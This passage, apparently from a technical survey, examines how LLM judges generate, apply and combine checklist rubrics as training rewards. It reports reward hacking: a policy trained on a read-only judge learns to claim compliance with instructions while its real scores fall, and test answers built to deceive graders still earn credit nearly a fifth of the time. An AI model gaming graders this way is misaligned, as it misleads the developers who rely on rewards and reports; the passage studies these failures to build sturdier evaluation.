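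The annotators did not write the instructions, and their checklist items can also mislead the judge. Sun and colleagues describe a user who wanted a polite email explaining that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human-written items rewarded completeness, so the judge preferred a long reply with topics the user hadn't raised over the short reply that was labelled as better. Items written by experts can also contradict each other. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, reproduces physicians' items for someone in labour at a small rural health post. One item awards 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour, and another deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

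None of this accounts for the gap, since the same judges saw the same pairs each time. But agreement with a preference label does not show that the checklist items favour an answer for the right reason, which is also true of the filter in *OpenRubrics*.

### When a judge does better without items

On other pairs, machine-written checklist items have made judging worse. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.6% without items to 42.9% with items it had written from the instruction alone. On a larger set of human preferences, its accuracy fell from 67.1% to 55.2%.

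On questions like JudgeBench's, the better answer is often just the correct one. An item such as "Does the answer explain its steps?" doesn't help a judge assess correctness and may bias it towards a well-presented wrong answer. When the generator could see sample answers, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench rose to 66.8%, but its accuracy on the human preferences was still slightly lower than with no items. On both sets, a second judge, Llama 3.1 405B, was also slightly less accurate than with no items.

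Sun and colleagues found a similar loss on three standard benchmarks, where GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without checklist items and 78.5% with items it wrote itself. A judge's general impression is usually right on the pairs in such benchmarks, and a narrow checklist can override it. On RubricBench the general impression was often wrong, so the judges had less accuracy to lose.

### Each model has its own criteria

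*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) found differences between models that look more systematic than random, so running one generator several times might not average them out. In the paper's framework, GER-Eval, five models wrote criteria for judging dialogue, news summaries, summaries of biomedical papers and replies to instructions, with one list for each task. They then scored texts using those criteria. The researchers describe the results as "consistent within models but fragmented across them".

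Siro and colleagues compared the scores that each model gave with and without worked examples. In their table, the correlation is above 0.8 for only 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, although they report that most exceed it. Scoring was least stable on the biomedical summaries, which call for factual knowledge.

Overlap with human criteria also depended on the task. For replies to instructions, between 67% and 100% of a model's distinct criteria matched a human one, compared with 20% to 80% for news summaries. The models' criteria seem to be closer to people's on tone and helpfulness than on what a summary should contain. A policy trained on one model's checklist items would learn that model's reading, and a second list from the same model might not reveal any mistakes in it.

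### Editing answers to pass the items

Choosing between two finished answers is an indirect test of items meant for training, because a policy in training changes its answers in order to pass. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, imitated that change. They took 105 health questions from HealthBench and had GPT-5.6-Terra answer them. Three other models, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus-5, each wrote a checklist from the questions alone. GPT-5.6-Terra then edited its answers as little as possible so that they passed every item on one of these checklists. A judge graded the answers before and after with the physicians' items, and the researchers calculated:

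gain = (physicians' items passed after − physicians' items passed before) ÷ physicians' items failed before

With Opus-5's checklists, the answers failed 11% fewer of the physicians' items after the edits. With the other two models' checklists, the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Making the answers worse had a much larger effect. When GPT-5.6-Terra edited them to fail every machine-written item, they also failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' items they had previously passed.

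Machine-written items therefore seem to cover much of what a strong model already gets right and little of what it still gets wrong. This suits training poorly, because a policy can gain reward only from items it is failing. Editing an answer to satisfy a whole list could damage other parts of it, but editing for one item at a time gave similar results. In 82% to 87% of cases, fixing a single failed machine-written item fixed none of the physicians' items that the answer had failed.

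These questions were not chosen to mislead judges, and the generators are much more recent than most of those in RubricBench. But the study covers only one field, and the difference between improving and worsening edits did not hold for answers from two other models, Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Skalnes and colleagues also show how much an overlap score depends on the definition of a match. Their score was about 0.5 when a model rated similarity on a scale, and as low as 0.1 when one item had to logically entail the other. The 26% to 54% of human items recovered in RubricBench could also change under a different definition.

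### Four attempts to write better items

Shen and colleagues split broad items into narrower ones. Dhole gives the model that generates the checklist items that experts wrote for similar questions. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for bad answers that pass a rubric, then repair the rubric. Sun and colleagues learn items from pairs of answers with preference labels. These methods differ greatly in how much human work they need.

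| Method | Human input | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting and filtering (RRD) | None | JudgeBench accuracy of 73.3%, against 55.6% with no items; no gain over the judge's own items in a rerun on RubricBench |
| Retrieving expert items (RubricRAG) | A stock of expert-written rubrics | Share of physicians' items missed fell from 56% to 41% |
| Attack and repair (RubricArmor) | None | Average accuracy on nine sets of pairs rose from 70.1% to 77.1%; no result on RubricBench |
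| Learning from labelled pairs (Support Vector Rubrics) | About 36,600 labelled pairs | RubricBench accuracy rose from 59.0% to 82.8%, against 83.1% with human items |

Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD) splits checklist items that are too broad. The generator proposes items based on eight sample answers, then splits any item that more than two of those answers pass. For the landlord, "Is the message kind?" might become "Does it thank the tenants?" and "Does it avoid warning them of consequences?" RRD also removes near-duplicates, and it stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the average list grew from about 7 items to about 20.

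Shen and colleagues justify the method with a bound on the probability that the weighted items favour the wrong answer. In simplified form:

P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−½ × (w·μ)² ÷ (wᵀΣw))

Here w is the list of weights, μ measures how well each item tracks the true preference, and Σ measures how far the items' errors vary together. Adding informative items lowers the bound, while adding items that share the same errors raises it. The bound assumes that every item points in the right direction, which nobody can check without labels. As a substitute, the researchers drop any item that favours answers from the small model Llama 3 8B over answers from GPT-4o. An item that rewarded a harmless habit of GPT-4o's, such as opening every email with good wishes, would pass this filter.

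The source of the sample answers also matters. JudgeBench accuracy was 73.3% with samples from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 60.3% when Llama 3.1 8B replaced Gemini. RRD needs strong answers because they show which items are too easy to pass, whereas the candidate-based checklists in the previous section deliberately used weak ones to expose ways of failing. In the rerun on RubricBench, RRD scored 57.6%, slightly below the 59.0% for the judge's own items, but the researchers who ran it were promoting a rival method.

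For each new health question, Dhole's method finds 20 similar questions and gives the generator the physicians' items for them. This raised the rank correlation between the resulting scores and scores from the physicians' own rubrics from 0.43 to 0.55. Examples chosen at random raised it to 0.47, so about a third of the gain came from including any physician-written items as examples.

The lists became more repetitive. One list rewards advice to transfer the patient to a better-equipped hospital and also penalises failing to stress the transfer, which counts the same point twice. Retrieval works only where experts have already written items for similar questions. It is likely to suit medicine better than personal messages, because similar medical cases often call for similar advice, while two landlords may mean different things by "kindly".

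RubricArmor targets the kind of weakness that let reply B pass. One model writes an answer that passes every item but has a serious defect, another confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric until the answer fails. This repeats for up to seven rounds. The first model could easily write something like reply B, and the third would then add an item against veiled threats. The deliberate attack seems to matter, since when the system wrote sample answers without trying to exploit the rubric, average accuracy was only 72.8%, below the best competing method's 74.0%.

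The result still depends on what a model labels as a defect. If the model that confirms defects interpreted "Don't mention late fees" literally, it would not flag reply B. The search is also limited to bad answers that pass. The SQL checklist failed a good answer too, and the attack is not designed to find that kind of error.

**Learning from labelled pairs.** Sun and colleagues come closest to matching human items. A model looks at a preferred answer and a rejected one and proposes items that the preferred answer satisfies better. After three rounds of additions and pruning, the bank holds 1,024 items. For a new instruction, a small neural network selects six of them, and the method compares two answers by calculating:

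margin = Σ αᵢ(x) × wᵢ × zᵢ

αᵢ(x) measures how relevant item i is to the instruction x, wᵢ is the item's general importance, and zᵢ records which answer the judge prefers on that item and how clearly. A positive margin favours the first answer. The researchers fit α and w to the labelled pairs and write new items for the pairs that the current bank gets wrong or barely gets right.

The labels come from HelpSteer3, which is also a source for RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping texts, but the same annotators' tastes may still have shaped both. On the three standard benchmarks, their method averaged 87.2%, barely above the judge's 87.0% with no items. One of the most heavily weighted items in the bank rewards a reply for inviting the user to continue the conversation, which annotators may like but few users ask for.

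Although overall accuracy was nearly equal, the learned and human items reflected different readings of some requests. On 27% of the RubricBench pairs, only one of the two sets led to the right choice. When a user asked for a self-introduction to be polished, grading with the learned items led to the choice of a list of suggestions over the polished text, because no item checked whether the reply had done the task. When another user pasted in 29 unlabelled numbers, it led to the choice of a confident calculation over a clarifying question, the same mistake as in the savings example. Safety accuracy was 83.8% with the learned items and 92.5% with the human items.

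Much of the method's accuracy comes from weighting the checklist items. When Sun and colleagues kept the same six items for each instruction but counted them equally, accuracy on RubricBench fell from 82.8% to 64.3%.

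## Scoring items one at a time and adding up the verdicts

The judge marks each answer against every checklist item, and a formula turns the marks into a single reward. Either step can lead training to reward the wrong reading, even if every item captures what the landlord meant.

### One call to the judge

In the simplest arrangement, the judge receives the instruction, one reply and one item, and returns a reason followed by a yes or a no. Given reply B and the item "Says that rent is due on Friday", it might write that the message reminds the tenants about Friday, and answer yes. Each item needs a separate call for each reply, so checking eight replies against five items takes 40 calls.

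Deciding whether an answer meets a rubric item can require a lot of interpretation. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes a judge prompt under which an answer must meet every part of an item but need not include the examples the item lists. One item asks for a warning that iron supplements can upset the stomach, "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation", and an answer that mentions only cramps still passes. Without this exception, which applies to every item, one judge might require all three symptoms while another might treat them as illustrations.

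Some answers don't contain enough information for a yes or a no. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, lets the judge reply that it cannot assess an item, and the developer chooses whether to skip the item, fail it or give partial credit. The framework also requires a reason for every verdict, though Rao and Callison-Burch warn that models produce these reasons after the fact. A plausible reason helps a person spot a misreading, but it may not be how the judge reached its verdict.

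Giving the judge the whole checklist and asking for all the verdicts in one pass takes less compute. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites the halo effect, long known from studies of human raters, as a reason to judge items separately. A rater who likes one thing about a person tends to rate them higher on everything else, and a judge that finds a reminder warm might likewise pass it as short when it isn't. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judging items together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also led a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to give more yes verdicts, especially on items in the first part and the middle of the list. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. For long research tasks, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found only small and mixed differences, and recommends small batches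 or single items where the budget allows.

### How often the verdicts are right

The most detailed test of single verdicts is *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which contains 3,486 of them. In the paper, "rubric" means a single item, so "rubric-level" results are for items judged separately, and "checklist-level" results are for a whole list judged in one pass. The items, all written or checked by people, come from six existing benchmarks. Nine open models wrote the answers, so the failures are ones that models produce.

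Pan and colleagues labelled the verdicts in three stages:

1. Four models marked whole checklists in one pass. The researchers dropped every item on which all four agreed.
2. The same four models judged the disputed items again, one by one, and gave reasons. If they now agreed, their verdict became the label. This produced the easy set of 2,034 items.
3. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four models' reasons and gave their own verdicts. If the two agreed, the item went into the hard set, which has 1,452 items. The researchers discarded the rest.

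The benchmark contains about a sixth of the original 20,685 items. It excludes the plainest items because nobody disputed them, and the most ambiguous ones because the arbiters could not settle them. Yet a judge's reading matters most on ambiguous items. For example, the benchmark would exclude a curt but polite reminder if two careful arbiters disagreed over whether it was kind.

Two people checked 160 of the labels and agreed with 85% of them. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on items that deserve a yes and its accuracy on items that deserve a no, so guessing scores 50%.

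GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as their judge, scored 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard set. On the hard set, o3 reached 84.8% and Gemini-3-Pro 83.0%. Because o3 helped set the hard labels, part of its score is agreement with itself, though DeepSeek-R1 had the same advantage and reached only 73.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (55.7%) and GPT-4.1 (63.1%) were at a disadvantage because they were two of the four models whose disagreements defined the hard set. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about today's judges.

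On a sample from both sets, Pan and colleagues compared separate judging with a single pass, and verdicts with reasoning against verdicts without.

| How the judge worked | Qwen2.5-32B (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All items in one pass, no reasoning | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| All items in one pass, with reasoning | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| One item at a time, no reasoning | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| One item at a time, with reasoning | 77.4 | 82.2 |

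The design of the benchmark favours separate judging. An item was included only if one-pass judging had produced a dispute, and GPT-4.1 was one of the four models whose item-by-item verdicts became the labels for the easy items. Qwen2.5-32B wasn't used for labelling, so its gain of 7.5 points is better evidence than GPT-4.1's gain of almost 12. On the hard items alone, the gains fall to 5 and 4 points. Both judges did better in one pass on hard items drawn from system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), perhaps because items from the same prompt are easier to interpret together.

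Judging items in separate calls, with reasoning, also reduced the differences between judges. GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 each graded the same answers from a small model. When they judged all the items in one pass without reasoning, their pass rates ranged from 55% to 80%. With separate calls and reasoning, the rates ranged from 62% to 74%. The narrower range means the reward depends less on which judge the developer chooses, although all three judges could still share a misreading.

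Five types of item stayed difficult for most of the judges: keeping to a topic, following a required format, meeting a general standard of quality, completing the task, and staying in character. For one item of the last type, judges had to decide whether a reply fits the persona of "a painfully shy 11 year old girl". Accuracy on items about tone was better than might be expected, and was above the overall figure for three of the four judges tested. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern when two judges marked research reports against 931 expert-written items. The judges disagreed on 21.5% of verdicts overall, compared with 28% of those about critical analysis and 14% to 15% of those about depth or listing things.

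### When a program should do the checking

Some of the judges' errors were on items that need no interpretation. In Pan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was right about the order of elements only 61% of the time and about numerical limits 69% of the time. A few lines of code could check many such items.

Liu and Wang's system, ReVeR, pairs a generator that writes items from the instruction alone with a judge that can run Python. Mechanical items, such as word counts, forbidden terms and valid formats, are those whose verdict a program can compute from the text of the answer. For other items, such as relevance, the judge reads the answer and reasons about it. The judge decides which items need a program, and in the training examples it ran a program in 59% of cases.

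In one example, a user asks for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. One reply has 16 and the other has 13. ReVeR's judge counted them with a program and chose the reply with 16 in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, a rival system that compares two replies by reading them, generated the same rubric item for the letter count but chose the reply with 13 every time.

A judge that only reads an answer can also give it credit for claiming to follow the instructions. Liu and Wang used Rubric-ARM's verdicts to train a policy with GRPO, then tested it on 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that programs can check. The number of answers that explicitly claimed to comply rose from one before training to 56 after, while the policy's average score fell from 77.0 to 73.8. Policies trained with ReVeR produced at most two such answers each, and their scores rose.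 An answer's claim to be brief does not affect the result when a program counts its words, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

RLR3, from *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), divides the work further. It trains models to answer questions about images. For an item with a definite answer, such as the time on a clock, one model extracts the value from the policy's answer and a program compares it with the target. The extracting model never sees the target, because it might copy the target instead of reporting what the policy wrote. It doesn't see the image either, because it might work out the answer itself and credit the policy with it. Items without a definite answer go to a judge.

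Yu and colleagues also stop the generator from presenting judgements as values that a program can check. For example, an item about whether an answer correctly describes a man in a red hat standing beside a bicycle could become a true/false field. A model would have to fill in that field, so checking it with a program would add nothing.

To test the arrangement, Yu and colleagues built 1,000 faulty answers of four kinds. Some never stated a final answer, and others tried to trick the grader. The table shows the percentage that wrongly received credit and the accuracy on ordinary answers.

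| Setting | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Credit for answers with no conclusion | Credit for answers built to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0 | 11.5 | 18.0 |
| Without the program | 95.3 | 15.1 | 21.2 |
| Extracting model sees targets and images | 94.6 | 15.7 | 22.4 |

Accuracy on ordinary answers hardly changed, so a routine test would not have revealed the difference. It would still affect training, which reinforces whatever behavior earns credit. Even the full method rewarded nearly a fifth of the deceptive answers.

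Code suits an item when the computation matches the item's intended meaning. It removes the judge's misreading but not the generator's. A program can check "Does not contain the words 'late fee'" perfectly, and it will pass reply B every time. It is also tempting to rewrite items so that a program can check them, such as by changing "briefly" to "under 80 words".

### What a judge misses when it sees one item

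An item can lose some of its meaning when it is taken off its list. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) grouped expert-written items under broader headings and edited good answers to break particular items. The judge then had to identify exactly the broken ones. When an answer broke a single item, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 26.8% of the time if it saw each item alone and 30.8% if it also saw the headings above the item. Llama 3.1 405B succeeded 33.9% and 37.3% of the time. Adding the headings helped in all six comparisons, by half a point to four points.

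In the landlord example, "Greets the tenants" might sit under the heading "Is kind to the tenants". A judge that saw the heading would be less likely to accept "Attention, all tenants!" as a greeting. But accuracy fell in all six comparisons when the judge first looked for headings the response violated and then checked only the items under those. If the judge missed a violated heading, it never checked the items under it.

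Items can also depend on one another. Suppose the landlord's list includes "Puts the due date in the first sentence", and a reply opens with "Rent is due on Thursday". A judge that sees only this item could reasonably say yes, and the reply would earn credit for putting the wrong day in the first sentence. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as credit that counts even though the condition that justifies it is missing. A better judge would not help, because each verdict may be right on its own.

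Their method, GEAR, links such items before training. A prerequisite link means that one item deserves less credit if another fails. An activation link means that an item applies only in some cases. A penalty for leaving out a medical caveat, for instance, should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. GEAR adjusts the judge's score for each item as follows:

adjusted score of item i = pᵢ × Π (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ) × λⱼᵢ)

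Here pᵢ is the judge's estimate that the answer meets item i. The product runs over the items j on which item i depends, and qⱼ is the adjusted score of each. λ is the fraction of credit item i keeps if item j is not met: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation link. If the judge gives the Thursday reply 0.1 for naming Friday and 0.9 for putting the date first, a strong link reduces the 0.9 to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

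*Interlock* (2026), which concerns long tasks carried out by AI agents, has a stricter rule: an item earns nothing unless everything it depends on is met. Lv and colleagues tried strict gating in training and found it worse than ignoring the links. Averaged over three benchmarks, a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.0 with strict gating, 66.4 with a plain weighted sum and 72.6 with GEAR. The three methods ranked in the same order for a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B. Under strict gating, one item wrongly marked "no" removes the credit for every item that depends on it. Drawing the links also requires interpretation, such as deciding what a date in the first sentence is for.

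### Rules for combining the verdicts

The most common formula is the weighted share of items met:

reward = Σ wᵢvᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

wᵢ is the weight of item i, and vᵢ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The weights of the landlord's four items add up to 280. Reply A, the kind message of 95 words, fails only the length item, which is worth 60, and scores 220 ÷ 280 = 0.79. Reply B, the veiled threat, scores 1.

Suppose somebody notices the threat and adds a fifth item, "Does not hint at penalties", with a weight of 80. Reply A passes it and scores 300 ÷ 360 = 0.83. Reply B fails it and scores 280 ÷ 360 = 0.78, so A is now narrowly ahead.

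**All or nothing.** The reward is the product of the verdicts:

reward = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

Under the strict rule, a response that fails any item gets a reward of zero. This is faithful to an instruction whose parts are all compulsory, since doing well on one part can't make up for failing another. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a policy trained with this rule scored 58.1, compared with 53.6 for one trained on the share of items met and 55.7 for one trained on the average of the two rewards. The benchmark's protocol also gives credit for meeting every item, which may have favoured the strict rule.

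With the five-item list, A and B both score 0, so GRPO does not favor the kind message over the threat. It learns from the group only if another reply passes every item. The rule also magnifies the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of sound items, and these errors are independent, a perfect answer to a ten-item list scores 0 about 40% of the time.

**A veto on violations.** Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, use a weighted share for most items but let a few cancel it. Their method trains models to describe images faithfully, and its Pitfall items name common mistakes, such as reporting an object that isn't there. If the judge confirms one of these mistakes, the answer loses all its credit, including the credit for a correct final answer:

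reward = 0 if the answer commits a listed violation; otherwise, the weighted share of the other items

If the threat item becomes a veto, B scores 0 and A keeps its 0.79. This is probably closest to what the landlord would want, since a threat, unlike an extra 15 words, spoils a friendly reminder. But a veto also lets one verdict cancel all the others, and whether a sentence hints at penalties is open to interpretation. Tian and colleagues reduce one source of error by wording each Pitfall as the avoidance of a mistake, so "yes" always means that the answer is good, and a technical failure of the judge never triggers the veto.

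| Rule | A, four items | B, four items | A, five items | B, five items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted share | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Share with equal weights | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Veto on hints of penalties | – | – | 0.79 | 0 |

None of the rules fixes the four-item list, because Reply B passes every item and any sensible formula would give it full marks.

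Yu and colleagues apply a similar gate to essential items. An answer scores zero if it fails one of them or only partly meets two, so success on additional items cannot make up for it. Liu and Wang instead put the hard rules first and use graded qualities only to separate answers that meet the same number of them:

reward = number of hard rules met + Σ quality scores ÷ (101 × number of qualities)

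Each quality score runs from 0 to 100, so the second part always stays below 1. Suppose the hard rules are to name Friday, stay under 80 words and leave out "late fee", and the only graded quality is kindness. Reply A breaks the word limit but meets the other two rules and gets 90 for kindness, for a total of 2.89. Reply B is a threat, but it meets all three rules and gets 20 for kindness, for a total of 3.20. Reply B would win whatever the kindness scores were, because it meets one more rule.

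**Bonuses and penalties.** A weighted share gives an answer credit for things it merely avoids. On the landlord's original list, a blank message is under 80 words and does not contain "late fee", so it scores (60 + 80) ÷ 280 = 0.5. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) separates required items from bonus items, which can only add to the reward, and penalty items, which can only subtract from it. If the late-fee item became a penalty, the blank message would earn credit only for its length, and its score would drop to 60 ÷ 200 = 0.3.

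### Weights are a reading too

The fifth item, which penalises threats, puts reply A ahead only because it is worth more than 60 points. Reply A loses 60 points for length, and reply B loses the points for the threat item. If that item were worth 50, A would score 0.82 and B 0.85, and training would favour the threat even though the judge had correctly applied an item against it. The landlord never said how many extra words were as bad as a threat, so the generator made up that trade-off.

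Developers sometimes set priorities for a whole dataset in one sentence. Tian and colleagues told their rubric generator that faithfulness to the image usually matters far more than sound reasoning, which matters more than following the instruction. Only 12% of the resulting 352,938 items are about following the instruction. This ranking may be sensible for training a model to describe images, but it is an interpretation of what users care about, and it applies to every rubric in the dataset.

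Splitting one quality into several items can give it more weight than anyone intended. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) warns that overlapping items reward the same behaviour more than once. If a generator splits "kindly" into a greeting, a "please" and a thank-you, and gives each the same weight as "briefly", kindness counts three times as much as brevity. The guide distinguishes overlap from dependence. "The code compiles" and "the code passes its tests" are linked, but a rubric can keep both because they check different things.

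*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an item in a weighted sum adds the same amount to the score however hard it is to meet, so a policy can meet the easy items and neglect the one that matters. Its method groups related items and gives credit for a group only when the answer meets all of them. A reminder that opened with "Hello all" and then made a threat could not earn partial credit for kindness.

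How much the combining rule matters depends on where the weights come from. When Qian and colleagues kept the items and verdicts fixed and tried three alternatives to a simple weighted average, accuracy in choosing the better answer rose by at most 0.3 points and fell by as much as 1.7. The alternatives mostly rearranged importance scores that a model had assigned, which doesn't make those scores more accurate. By contrast, the learned weights that helped Sun and colleagues so much were based on evidence about what people preferred.

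### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, do without assigned weights when they calculate the reward. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to estimate a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Yazdani and colleagues treat each answer from the policy as a student and each item as an exam question. The chance that an answer of quality z passes item j is:

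P(yes) = Φ(aⱼ × (z − bⱼ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. bⱼ is the item's difficulty, the quality at which an answer has an even chance of passing. aⱼ is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates good answers from bad ones. A small network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the item, and it keeps learning from new verdicts as the policy changes. The reward is the value of z that best fits all the verdicts, under the prior assumption that most answers are close to average.

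Take two new replies, C and D, and three items with equal discrimination. An average reply passes the first item 98% of the time, the second 50% and the third 16%.

| Item | Difficulty | Reply C | Reply D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Friday | −2 | No | Yes |
| Is under 80 words | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Does not hint at penalties | 1 | Yes | No |
| Share of items met | | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Estimated quality | | −0.02 | 0.27 |

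With equal weights the replies tie. Item response theory puts D ahead, because failing an item that nearly every reply passes is strong evidence of a poor answer. (The figures assume that quality varies with a standard deviation of 1.) The landlord might well agree here, since a reminder that doesn't name the day is useless. But the method takes into account only that the item is easy, and easy items can be trivial. If the first item were "Greets the tenants", with the same difficulty, the scores would not change, and a threatening message that greets the tenants would outscore a harmless one that doesn't.

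The method also cannot correct for a bad list. Passing one more item always raises the estimate if the other verdicts stay the same, so a reply that passes all four of the landlord's original items still gets the highest possible score.

Yazdani and colleagues compared this reward with the ordinary weighted share in training, on four sets of medical, scientific and general prompts. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the average share of items met was 1.7 points higher with this reward, and most of the gains on the medical and scientific prompts came on harder items. With two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each figure comes from a single training run. The comparison measures only how well responses met the items, so it cannot show whether the items matched what users meant.

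The same model can reduce the work of separate judging. Some verdicts reveal more than others about which answers are better, and the system can obtain those first. When it judged only half of the items, the average score stayed within 0.1 points of the weighted share with full judging, and each training step on the medical and scientific prompts took about a quarter less time. The system tends to skip items whose verdicts it can already predict. These could easily include a rule that almost every reply obeys, such as one against threats, so a policy that had just begun to break the rule might go unnoticed for a while.

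All of this assumes that an answer has one underlying quality, and that every item becomes easier to pass as that quality rises. The instruction "briefly and kindly" fits this assumption poorly, because the words that make a reminder kinder also make it longer. Yazdani and colleagues suggest estimating several qualities when a rubric contains explicit trade-offs. Training would still need a single number, so somebody would have to decide how much brevity to give up for a little more kindness.

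## Reducing disagreement over what an item means

A judge has to decide what counts as kind before deciding how much brevity to give up for kindness. Even careful judges can interpret the same checklist item differently. He et al. measured how often this happens with general principles and tried to reduce it in two ways, by telling judges how to interpret a rule and by rewriting the rule.

### How often judges disagree

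The researchers took 56 principles from an early version of Claude's constitution and turned each into a requirement. For example, an instruction to choose the reply that most encourages freedom and equality became a requirement that the response "must support and encourage" them. Five open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, judged whether replies in 1,000 real conversations from WildChat met each requirement, answering yes or no without giving reasons.

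The measure of disagreement is the entropy of the verdicts:

entropy = −Σ p(y) × log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of judges who gave verdict y. Suppose five judges decide whether reply B, the veiled threat to the tenants, is kind. If four say no and one says yes, the entropy is −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2), or about 0.72 bits. A three-to-two split gives 0.97, an even split would give 1, and a unanimous verdict gives 0. Entropy doesn't depend on which side is right, so it would also be 0.72 if four judges called the threat kind and one didn't.

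For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. Judges disagreed in 94% of conversations about a rule that replies must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", and in 86% about one that replies must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit. They disagreed in 21% of conversations even about one of the least disputed rules, on respecting freedom of thought and religion.

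These figures probably overstate how often judges would disagree about a checklist item. The original principles compare two replies, while the reworded ones apply to every reply, whatever its subject. One judge could fail a soup recipe for not recognising a right to equality, and another could pass it because it denies nobody's rights. Items written for a single instruction should rarely be so irrelevant to the reply. The judges also gave no reasons, and Pan and colleagues found that scoring items separately, with reasoning, narrowed the spread between judges.

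### Telling judges how to interpret a rule

Courts have long had to interpret general wording, and lawyers have collected rules of thumb for this, called canons of construction. He and colleagues adapted 12 interpretive strategies from *Reading Law*, a handbook of these canons by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. Under the Narrow strategy, the judge must keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, and under the Broad strategy, it must serve the rule's purpose. The other ten are more specific. For example, under Omitted Case the judge must not stretch a rule to situations the rule doesn't address, and under Negative Implication it must treat a list as complete.

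Applied to "Don't mention late fees", the Narrow strategy would let reply B pass and the Broad strategy would not.

To find out how the judges interpret rules by default, the researchers took cases in which the Narrow and Broad instructions led to opposite verdicts and checked which verdict the judge had given without an instruction. All five models leaned towards broad readings on average, but most leaned narrow on some rules, including one against offending non-western cultural traditions. A judge with no instruction therefore leans broad or narrow in ways that vary from rule to rule and that the developer didn't choose.

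The researchers then tested all 12 strategies on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had divided the judges most. The table gives the average entropy.

| Rule | No strategy | Lowest with a strategy | Highest with a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (Negative Implication) | 0.79 (Narrow) |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (Surplus Meaning) | 0.71 (three strategies) |
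| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (Negative Implication) | 0.67 (Omitted Case) |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (Broad, Harmonization) | 0.55 (Negative Implication) |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 (Harmonization) | 0.57 (Consistent Usage) |

Most strategies reduced disagreement, but none was best for every rule. Negative Implication ranked first for two rules and last for another. Part of the improvement may also come from the choice of rules, because the researchers picked those with the most disagreement when judges had no strategy, and almost any change to the prompt might have lowered it somewhat. A developer who picks the strategy with the lowest entropy gets the reading that judges most easily agree on, which may not be what the rule's author meant.

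Narrowing the set of permitted strategies can raise entropy, although He and colleagues also argue that it cannot, because there are fewer to choose from. Suppose that under 12 strategies a reply gets ten yes verdicts and two no verdicts, an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the developer permits only two of the strategies, one that gives a yes and one that gives a no, the entropy rises to 1 bit. In the paper's appendix, the researchers built up a set of strategies one at a time, starting with the pair that disagreed most. Later additions often lowered the entropy, so removing them would raise it again.

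The claim holds on average for strategies picked at random. A random pair from those 12 would disagree about 30% of the time, for an average entropy of 0.30 bits. But developers don't pick strategies at random. If they kept only the two that led to a no, the entropy would drop to zero and the majority verdict would change from yes to no.

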